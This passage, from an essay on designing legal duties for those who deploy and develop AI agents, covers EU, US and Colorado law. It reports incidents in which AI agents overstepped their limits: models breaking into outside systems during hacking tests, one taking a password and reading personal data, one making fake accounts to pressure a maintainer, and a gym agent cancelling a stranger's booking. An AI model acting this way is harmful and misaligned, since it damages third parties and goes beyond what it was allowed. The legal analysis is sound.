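# Legal duties on those who run AI agents: designing and enforcing them

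## What a deployer of an AI agent is and what duties the law can impose

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as browsing the web, sending messages, paying bills or running code. Its deployer is the person or firm that runs it and sets its task and permissions. The developer, the company that trains the underlying model, is often someone else and may never learn what a particular deployer uses the model for. Governments that want to limit how much agents do without a human can impose limits on the deployer or the developer. The limits available for deployers are mostly established ones: registration, licences, approval by a named person, record-keeping and liability. The law already imposes versions of them on people who fly aircraft, sell medicines or design bridges.

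### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot only returns text for a reader to act on, whereas an agent can change things itself because of its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, for instance to open a supplier's invoice. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold stops it.

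*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of an agent: it breaks a goal into steps, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and revises its plan in light of results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference from a plain language model. For deployers, though, the lack of step-by-step approval matters most because it comes in degrees. The paper's range runs from a human confirming every action to the agent completing the whole chain alone.

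An AI agent can lose money directly because it acts on its decisions, while a chatbot only gives advice. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices to try to make a profit. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted but still lost money, because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a good deal since.

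The deployer decides how much of that power an agent gets by choosing its task, its tools, the accounts it can log in to, the money it can spend and the actions that must wait for a person's approval. A limit written into the agent's instructions ("never pay more than €1,000") holds only as long as the model follows it, and outsiders who can message the agent may persuade it not to, as the vending machine's customers did. The deployer can instead build the limit into the software around the model, with a payment card that has a €1,000 ceiling or a scaffold that holds any larger payment until a person releases it. Such a limit works whatever the model outputs. A rule that demands only "appropriate limits" will tend to produce written instructions, because they take almost no effort to add.

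EU law defines a deployer similarly, as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", with an exception for personal, non-professional use, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some US bills use "operator" to mean the deployer, but in the EU's AI Act the term also covers others in the supply chain, including the provider, which is whoever places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. One firm can be both provider and deployer.

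### One invoice agent, run three ways

Autonomy is a setting that the deployer chooses, and can change, on the same piece of software. Take an agent of a kind that Nannini and colleagues describe, which reads invoices from PDF files, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment. Suppose it works for a firm with 400 invoices a month. Of these, 350 are small and average €200, and 50 are large and average €9,000, for a total of €520,000. (All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.)

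In the first setting, a clerk approves each payment. At three minutes each, 400 payments a month take 20 hours. The agent saves the firm typing and matching, and a wrong payment goes out only if the clerk misses it.

In the second, the clerk approves only payments above €1,000. This leaves 50 decisions, which take two and a half hours and cover about 87% of the money. The other 350 payments, worth €70,000, go out without human review. The threshold also lets a dishonest supplier avoid review by splitting a €9,000 bill into ten bills of €900. A second limit, on the total paid to any one supplier in a month, would catch this, but someone has to think of adding it.

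The third setting is unattended operation, in which nobody approves anything. Somebody may still read the bank statement afterwards. If they do so once a week, about €120,000 leaves the account between checks when the agent works normally. If it malfunctions, only the account balance or any limit the bank applies restricts how much can leave.

The model, the scaffold and the firm are identical in all three cases. An inspector who examined the product before sale could not tell which setting the firm would pick, and the firm could switch the day after an inspection. A clerk who clicks through 400 requests without reading them can accidentally move the firm to something close to the third setting without touching the software. The practical argument for putting duties on deployers is that they know, or could know, how the agent actually runs.

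### Five duties, before harm and after it

Four of the five duties bind the deployer before anything has gone wrong.

- Registration means telling an authority that one runs an agent, without needing its permission. It leaves the agent as free as before, but a deployer who chooses unattended operation can no longer do so anonymously.
- A licence is permission that the deployer must obtain before running an agent and that the authority can withdraw. It limits autonomy through its conditions, which might rule out unapproved payments above a certain sum.
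- Sign-off is approval by a named human before an agent's action or work takes effect. It is the most direct limit, because the action has to wait.
- Logs are records of what the agent did and whether anyone was watching. They stop nothing by themselves, but they let an inspector or a court see how much the agent did alone.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm that the agent causes, applies after the harm occurs. It lets the deployer choose the agent's settings but changes how much each choice may cost. For example, a firm that expects to be liable for misdirected payments will add approvals where it thinks they are worth the clerk's time.

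Whether a duty applies before or after harm matters when drafting a rule. A regulator can penalise a deployer for a missing licence or missing logs even if the agent never makes a mistake, but such duties cost careful deployers as much as careless ones. Liability costs careful deployers little, but it works only if the victim can find the deployer and the deployer has enough money to pay. Deployers must keep logs before any harm occurs, though the logs are mostly useful afterwards. The duties to report an incident and to suspend a faulty agent begin at or just before the harm.

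### Where the law is written for agents

The law that governs AI agents was mostly not written for them. China has a policy specifically on agents, but the European Union has no dedicated framework, according to the law firm Steptoe, and governs them through overlapping laws written for other things. The main one is the AI Act, which covers AI in general.

The United States relies on still more general law. Few US statutes or court decisions mention AI agents explicitly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so courts apply the rules of contract, tort, agency (the law of acting on another's behalf) and computer access. A federal statute of 2000 on electronic signatures covers the "electronic agent", a program that acts "without review or action by an individual at the time of the action". A contract made through one can bind the person behind it if the program's act is legally attributable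 to that person. California has gone further for AI in general by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though other defences remain. Federal cybersecurity agencies have published guidance for organisations that adopt agents, recommending human oversight, logging and minimal access rights. None of these sources sets out a list of duties that a deployer must meet before switching an agent on.

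### The EU AI Act

The AI Act does contain such a list, the fullest in existence, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers wrote the Act before agents came into wide use. They argue that it tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, the European Commission takes the view that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

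The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most of the obligations apply to the second level, high-risk systems. Systems at the third level need only some transparency, and the Act leaves all others largely unregulated.

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, which Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises. The provider may intend it as a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under EU law, such as a lift, a toy or a vehicle. Or the provider may intend it for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. The second way has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not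 materially influence the outcome of a decision.

Deployers of high-risk systems owe the duties in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces in full. They must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
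- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents at once;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Article 26 covers the five duties only in part. It requires logs and oversight, but it does not require a human to approve each action. Its registration duty applies only to public bodies. Its closest equivalent to a licence is the authorisation that police must request from a court or an administrative authority when they use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular person already suspected or convicted of a crime. It does not cover compensation.

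Most of the Act's duties therefore depend on whether an agent counts as high-risk, and many agents do not, because the test is their intended purpose. In the table of common agents that Nannini and colleagues compile, a recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk. Coding, research and sales agents are not labelled high-risk, and an accounting agent is only if it judges creditworthiness. If the provider of the invoice agent above sells it for paying invoices, it falls outside the class, and its deployer owes none of the Article 26 duties in any of the three settings. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect high-risk status, since it cannot change what the system is for. The classification thus depends on what an agent is meant to do and almost not at all on how much it does alone, so a legislature that wants to limit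 autonomy itself would need a different test.

Agents sold for any purpose are harder to classify. For some time it was unclear whether a provider could keep one out of the high-risk class simply by declaring a harmless purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot. If the provider's terms, manuals and advertising present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the uses it excludes. A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses in all of these materials can still keep its system out of the class, and a deployer who then uses the agent for hiring may take on the provider's obligations. The AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the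 example of somebody connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank the applicants.

Article 26 binds deployers of high-risk systems. Under a literal reading of the Commission's draft, a firm that uses a general-purpose agent only to pay invoices could therefore owe every duty in that article because the seller advertised the agent for too wide a range of uses. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

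None of the Article 26 duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the delay in standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

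A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For agents, it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant change.

In the meantime, parts of the Act already apply to deployers of agents in the EU. They are subject to its bans, the ninth of which has applied since 2 December 2026. They must also support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus softened this duty so that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. Since 2 August 2026, some deployers have also had transparency duties, which *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) describes for employers. They must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public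 on matters of public interest, unless a human has exercised editorial control over the text. Unusually for the Act, this last duty depends on the setting. A publisher whose agent writes and posts articles on local politics must label them unless an editor controls what goes out.

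## Whether to bind the deployer, the developer or both

The drafter of a rule on agents must first decide whom it binds. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act binds deployers, other parts of the Act bind the firms that supply them, and the liability bills that members of the US Congress announced in autumn 2026 aim mostly at developers. *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, a paper on how tort law might treat agents, starts from a question that applies to any duty: "Who is best able to prevent harms?" For agents, the answer depends on the harm. The developer of the model inside the invoice agent can train it to ignore instructions that a fraudster hides in a PDF, while the firm that runs the agent decides whether it can also access the payroll account.

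### The proposal to ban full autonomy

One way to avoid the choice is to forbid anyone to build the most autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, argue for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls. On the first level, a program only displays the model's output. On the second, the model picks which of two paths the program takes. On the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and on the fourth it also decides what to do next and when to stop. They want to rule out only the fifth level, where the system writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

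"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, fare as autonomy rises. For some values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent that needs less guidance helps its user more, for instance, and an accurate one saves time. For safety, security and privacy, the paper finds that the risk grows with each level of autonomy. At the first four levels, the people who write the software decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open a route that nobody foresaw. The paper also recalls a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and only people checking one warning system against another found the error. It reports "no clear benefit" of full autonomy to set against such risks.

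That last judgment is harder to defend now. Companies widely use agents to produce software, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and a coding agent is of little use if it cannot run what it writes. The ban might still exempt agents that run their code on an isolated machine with no network, because they stay within predefined constraints. But then an agent's legality depends on that isolation, which the person running the agent can remove.

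Enforcement is the other difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues call for agreed levels of autonomy, reliable override systems and better ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits, but they do not say who would police the ban. Their own illustrations suggest that policing it would be hard. They describe each level with a line or so of sample code, and the line for full autonomy contains two commands, one to create code and one to execute it. A working scaffold takes more than that, but a competent programmer can write a simple one at home, unseen by any inspector, and connect it to somebody else's model. Running the agent is more visible, because it sends messages, makes payments and logs in to other people's systems, though these traces do not always identify the person running it. If the state cannot police the building of autonomous agents, it can still try to regulate how people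 run them.

### What the deployer controls

The strongest reason to bind deployers is that they choose the agent's task and permissions, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the agent's risks depend on those choices. For example, the same model can draft birthday invitations for one customer and pay suppliers for another. A developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects the model to a particular scaffold and set of accounts.

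The deployer is also closest to the harm. The invoice firm will probably be the first to notice a wrong payment, and it can switch the agent off the same day. The firm keeps the savings when it stops approving payments itself, so a duty on the firm makes it bear the cost of lax supervision as well.

A duty on deployers also covers more agents. California and New York have put their new duties on large developers of advanced models, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy. A deployer's duty applies whichever model the agent uses, including one downloaded free from a developer abroad. Its weakness is that there are far more deployers than developers, and many of them are small firms or individuals.

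### What only the developer can see or change

A deployer cannot look inside a model or retrain it. The invoice firm can cap payments, but it has no good way to find out how often its model would treat text in an invoice as an order, so it depends on what the companies upstream tell it. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that deployers may lack both timely information and the technical means to monitor or override an agent, in which case the law would give them duties they cannot carry out. They point to ordinary software in the US, where vendors have sometimes left users to manage risks they had no practical control over.

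Some safeguards also work better when the developer installs them once. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when built into the model than when added to thousands of separate scaffolds. There are few leading developers, so a regulator can get to know each of them, and they are rich enough to pay for testing and damages.

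Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A policy brief from the think tank interface presents this as a parallel for agents. The parallel is imperfect because a carmaker designs how much the car does alone, whereas the invoice firm sets that for its agent. If liability should follow whoever decides on the autonomy, the principle that makes the carmaker liable for a car would often make the deployer liable for an agent.

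### Who wants what in 2026

The debate in the United States is more about whether to pass new rules than about whom they should bind. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Existing law may not ensure that. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the same report that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and leave nobody liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps remain in liability, especially for model developers.

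Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has broken with the White House over this. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, he called agents a product. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a recklessly made agent causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His AI Agent Accountability Act, as he announced it, would also cover users who deploy an agent recklessly. Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to impose strict liability on developers, meaning a duty to pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Stanciuc describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would impose strict liability on developers.

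California's law barring defendants from blaming the AI already covers both deployers and developers, as Srinivasan (2026) notes, but a claimant must still establish that the defendant owed a duty.

The EU's AI Act places separate obligations on the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer. Providers of the most capable models have the most demanding model duties, and must notify the Commission's AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. A voluntary code most directly shows how to comply. Providers that follow it must assess four dangers, including loss of control and offensive hacking, and test the model with tools and a scaffold attached.

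A recent change addresses the complaint that deployers lack information about the systems they use. Under Article 25, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a firm that puts another firm's system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider must then help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider owes it technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It owes none of this if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so a cautious supplier can easily avoid the duty. The Act also does not settle who compensates victims. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to help with that, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation after incidents with agents, including some that happened in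 testing, before any commercial release.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

Those incidents are the best available test of the two cases. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused a break-in Hugging Face reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model used only inside the company. OpenAI first treated the intrusion as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their makers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

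Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in its own records and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had entered the live systems of outside organisations in three of them. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment, built by an outside testing firm called Irregular, open to the internet.

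In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, described in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and issued a command to abandon the task. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software, and seven more attempts to give up also failed. The model then found a stranger's machine, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

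In all these cases the developer was also running the agent, so a law binding either one would have reached the right company. It is harder to tell which duty would have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the model, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Whoever runs an agent is responsible for its security, but the model's dispositions are the responsibility of whoever trains it.

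A duty to confine the agent, and to check that the confinement works before starting, would probably have prevented all four Anthropic incidents. A deployer can cut off a model's network connection without understanding how the model was trained.

In the British case, by contrast, the deployer and the developer were separate organisations. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute has since tightened its test environments, which it says must prevent harm however a model behaves, but it also found that alignment failures contributed to the incident. A rule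 that bound only the deployer or only the developer would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

It is unclear what the developer's share of the duty should require. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so a duty only to disclose would have changed little. A duty to ship safeguards would not have helped either, because the models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

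Of the duties on deployers, registration would have been the least informative, since the authorities would have learned only that two well-known AI companies run AI agents. Sign-off would have taken about 2,350 hours, at one minute for each of the 141,006 runs, and the approver would have missed the problem, believing like everyone else that the network was closed. Logs were more useful, because Anthropic could find its incidents by searching the transcripts it had kept. Its first search missed the fourth case, but a wider search of 481 million transcripts, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no others of similar severity.

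A duty to search for rare faults and report them belongs with developers, because they can find faults that an individual deployer is unlikely to see. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the invoice agent went wrong at that rate, at one run per invoice and 400 invoices a month, its deployer would wait almost ten years on average to see a single case. This only illustrates the scale, because the tests set Claude to hacking with its safeguards off. Muncaster quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry currently has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

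Liability is the least certain issue. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. No employee told these agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not rely on the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thinks the defence of ignorance stops working after the second or third incident. Roll Call reports that Ohm sees a basis for civil claims in state tort law and in the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices. A victim of one of the laboratories would have a single company to sue, and that company could pay. If a small firm's agent had done the same damage, the firm might have had no money, and the developer would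 have blamed the firm's settings.

Article 26 would not have applied to any of this even if it had been in force, because hacking one's own test targets is not among the Act's high-risk purposes. The developer's duties begin earlier, during training, but the code expects a safety report on a specific model only by the time the provider places it on the market, so that deadline never arrives for a model kept inside the company.

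A legislature can avoid this by imposing the deployer's duties on anyone who runs an agent, regardless of who built the model or whether a customer ever sees the agent. The law can then require developers to do what deployers cannot do for themselves: test models with tools attached, search for rare faults and pass on what they find. Developers are likely to ask for an exemption for research and testing. A broad exemption would have excused every incident described here, so the drafter should limit it to tests that have no route to outside systems and require someone to check that before the test begins.

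## Identifying the responsible deployer when several parties supply the agent

A duty on whoever runs an agent works only if the authorities can tell who that is. In the laboratory incidents they could, because a single organisation had started each test and knew it had. Many other agents combine a model, scaffold, hosting and configuration from different parties. In August 2026 one such agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Melbourne. Journalists consulted a lawyer, who named four parties that might be liable but could not say which would have to pay.

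### What each party controls and can know

Suppose the invoice agent is built from several suppliers' parts. A developer trained the model, a software company wrote the scaffold, a volunteer published the add-on tool that reads PDFs, and a cloud company rents out the machine it all runs on. The firm's office manager connected the bank account, and a clerk gives the agent its task each morning.

The developer usually serves the model from its own computers, so the text of every step passes through those computers. The developer can block a request or close the customer's account, but it cannot tell whether a clerk looked at a payment before releasing it. If the firm downloaded an open model, the developer sees nothing. The scaffold's maker chooses the defaults, such as which actions wait for approval and what the log records, but may be unable to see how the product is used once a customer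 installs it. The cloud company can switch the machine off but has little reason to know what the machine is for. The office manager sets the payment limit, and the clerk may see only the agent's own report that everything went through.

Add-on tools are easy to overlook. Users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, give it new abilities by downloading "skills" from ClawHub, a public repository. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher named O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could reach other people's agents through that repository. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's author can therefore steer an agent without dealing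 with the firm that runs it.

The agencies also imagine an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logged actions appear to come from a trusted agent, which delays discovery. The damage required both the mistake that let the attacker in through the tool and the organisation's mistake of giving the agent the power to pay.

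Ethicists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems answerable for it. Agents that call other agents make the problem worse, because one company's agent can split up a task and pass the parts to other companies' agents, choosing them as it goes. No human then picked the combination, as Srinivasan points out, and the deployer may not know which agents acted on its behalf. Product liability rules for faulty components assume that somebody chose the components in advance. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, leaves open which of several companies should pay when their agents cause harm together.

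### The gym booking in Melbourne

ABC News in Australia broke the gym story on 10 August 2026. A man identified only as Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. The gym was in Melbourne, according to the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026).

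*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the original report, in which Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. This worked, and Andrew moved up to third.

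Andrew then asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The agent replied that the other customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). It apologised and wrote that it should have tried a dry run first. Andrew had it draft an email telling the software company about the flaw, then read the draft and told the agent to send it. The company declined to discuss specific security matters.

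The story depends largely on the account of Andrew, who works for a firm that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism for that reason. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that nobody had specified which Claude model was involved and that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. He added that any scaffold could have done the same. Even if some details are wrong, the case is useful to a drafter because everything in it is technically plausible and the parties are typical.

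Paganini (2026) reports in *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* that Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, ruled out holding the agent itself responsible, since Australian law does not treat software as a legal person. Delaney thought four parties might be responsible for the harm: Andrew, whoever designed the scaffold, the model's developer and even the company running the flawed booking system.

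Andrew is the obvious deployer, since he chose the scaffold and the task. The usual defence of him, that he never asked for anyone's removal, is a little generous, because nobody can move to the top of a queue without putting other people behind them. Still, he may have hoped for some legitimate option, and he did not know about the flaw. OpenClaw's designers could have made the agent stop before any cancellation, and Steinberger's remark that other scaffolds have the same weakness does not excuse OpenClaw. Anthropic could have trained the model to report such a flaw without using it. The booking company could have prevented this with one ordinary check, but a law on deployers would not cover the company because it ran no agent.

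The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded a day after the report. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access and to have a human approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. It advised online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly, and software developers to scan their products and authenticate users properly. It did not rule on fault or deal specifically with the makers of models and scaffolds. An approval prompt would have helped Andrew only if the scaffold had shown him that the reservation belonged to someone else.

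### How the EU and Colorado define the parties

Under the EU's AI Act, the gym case would have no deployer, because the definition excludes personal use like Andrew's. It might still have a provider. Article 3's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, also covers a firm that had somebody else develop the system. It applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so the makers of a free scaffold can be providers. But a scaffold arguably becomes an AI system only when somebody connects it to a model, in which case the nearest thing to a provider could be the user who connected them.

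A deployer can become a provider by putting a system to a high-risk use. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, it also becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. A staffing agency that puts its logo on another company's CV-ranking agent therefore takes on the maker's obligations without changing the code, although a contract between the two can allocate them differently. In all three cases, the original company no longer counts as the provider of that system.

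The rule on substantial modification will cause the most trouble for agents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines for it in June 2026. A firm can greatly change what an agent does by connecting a new tool or removing an approval step, without changing the software. If that counts as a substantial modification, many ordinary firms will become providers of products whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Otherwise, the original provider remains responsible for an agent with far more autonomy than the one it sold.

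Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with those who supply its model, tools and services, setting out the information and help each supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. In the invoice example, the volunteer would be exempt even if the agent were high-risk.

Colorado places makers of components in the same category as makers of whole systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance, so neither the gym booking nor the invoice agent falls within it. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. It defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado that "deploys" covered technology, a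 definition that Byte Back (2026) reports is unchanged from the law it replaces. The act does not define "deploys". The omission is tolerable when an employer buys one program for its recruiters, but much less so when a recruiter's own agent passes half the work to another party's agent.

The definition of a developer is more careful. It includes anyone who sells covered technology, makes a component intended for it, or deliberately modifies other software so that it becomes covered. It excludes firms that build for research or for their own internal use, though a firm that uses its own tool to choose staff is still a deployer. It also excludes developers when an unaffiliated party changes the system's intended use, and component makers when someone integrates their component into a covered system without their "actual knowledge".

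Colorado's wording handles modifications better than the EU's. A modification counts only if it materially changes the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use, so connecting another tool for the same job would probably not turn a deployer into a developer. The knowledge exception is weaker, because the author of a ClawHub-style skill has good reason not to ask what people do with it. "Knew or should have known" would have been a safer test.

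### Authority, benefit and Mobley v. Workday

Where no statute allocates the roles, American courts can turn to agency law, the rules on acting for somebody else. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes how its tests might apply. A deployer may have given actual authority through instructions, settings or permission toggles, or by repeatedly letting the agent take a certain type of action. A business may have given apparent authority if outsiders reasonably believed that the agent spoke for it. Someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it (ratification). Andrew's attempt to reverse the cancellation counts in his favour, but knowingly using the improved place afterwards would have weakened his position.

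Authority is hardest to judge when the user authorised the goal but not the means. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

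Yao would ask whether the harmful step was part of a plan the user had accepted or something the agent did without proposing it to him. If the agent departed from the plan on its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job for which the employer is usually not liable, and applies strict product liability, which points towards the developer. Cancelling a stranger's reservation looks like such a departure. But Yao mostly divides responsibility between a user and a developer, and the gym agent had one developer for the model and another for the scaffold. The analysis also depends on a log of the interaction, which a home user may not have kept.

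A vendor can also be an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants. A federal court in Northern California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. One of the tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job posting, from "strong" to "low", and reports the rating to the employer, according to the May 2025 order in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

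That order, the first of two steps, let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim. After the parties exchange evidence, employers typically ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge then examines it more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In the summer of 2026, Workday failed to remove the California-law claims and then failed to get an early appeal on the age claims, according to the docket in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

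The case has now reached the second step. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday filed two motions asking Judge Rita Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

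Workday's defence is an example of the problem of many hands. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, fewer than one in five of those employers had enabled one. An applicant cannot easily find out which employers did, because the settings are on the vendor's and the employers' systems.

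Workday may be right that it rejected nobody, and an employer may just as sincerely blame Workday's score. Only the two together know who switched the feature on and what it did, which is a reason not to make victims identify the deployer before they can begin a claim.

### Four ways to write the rule

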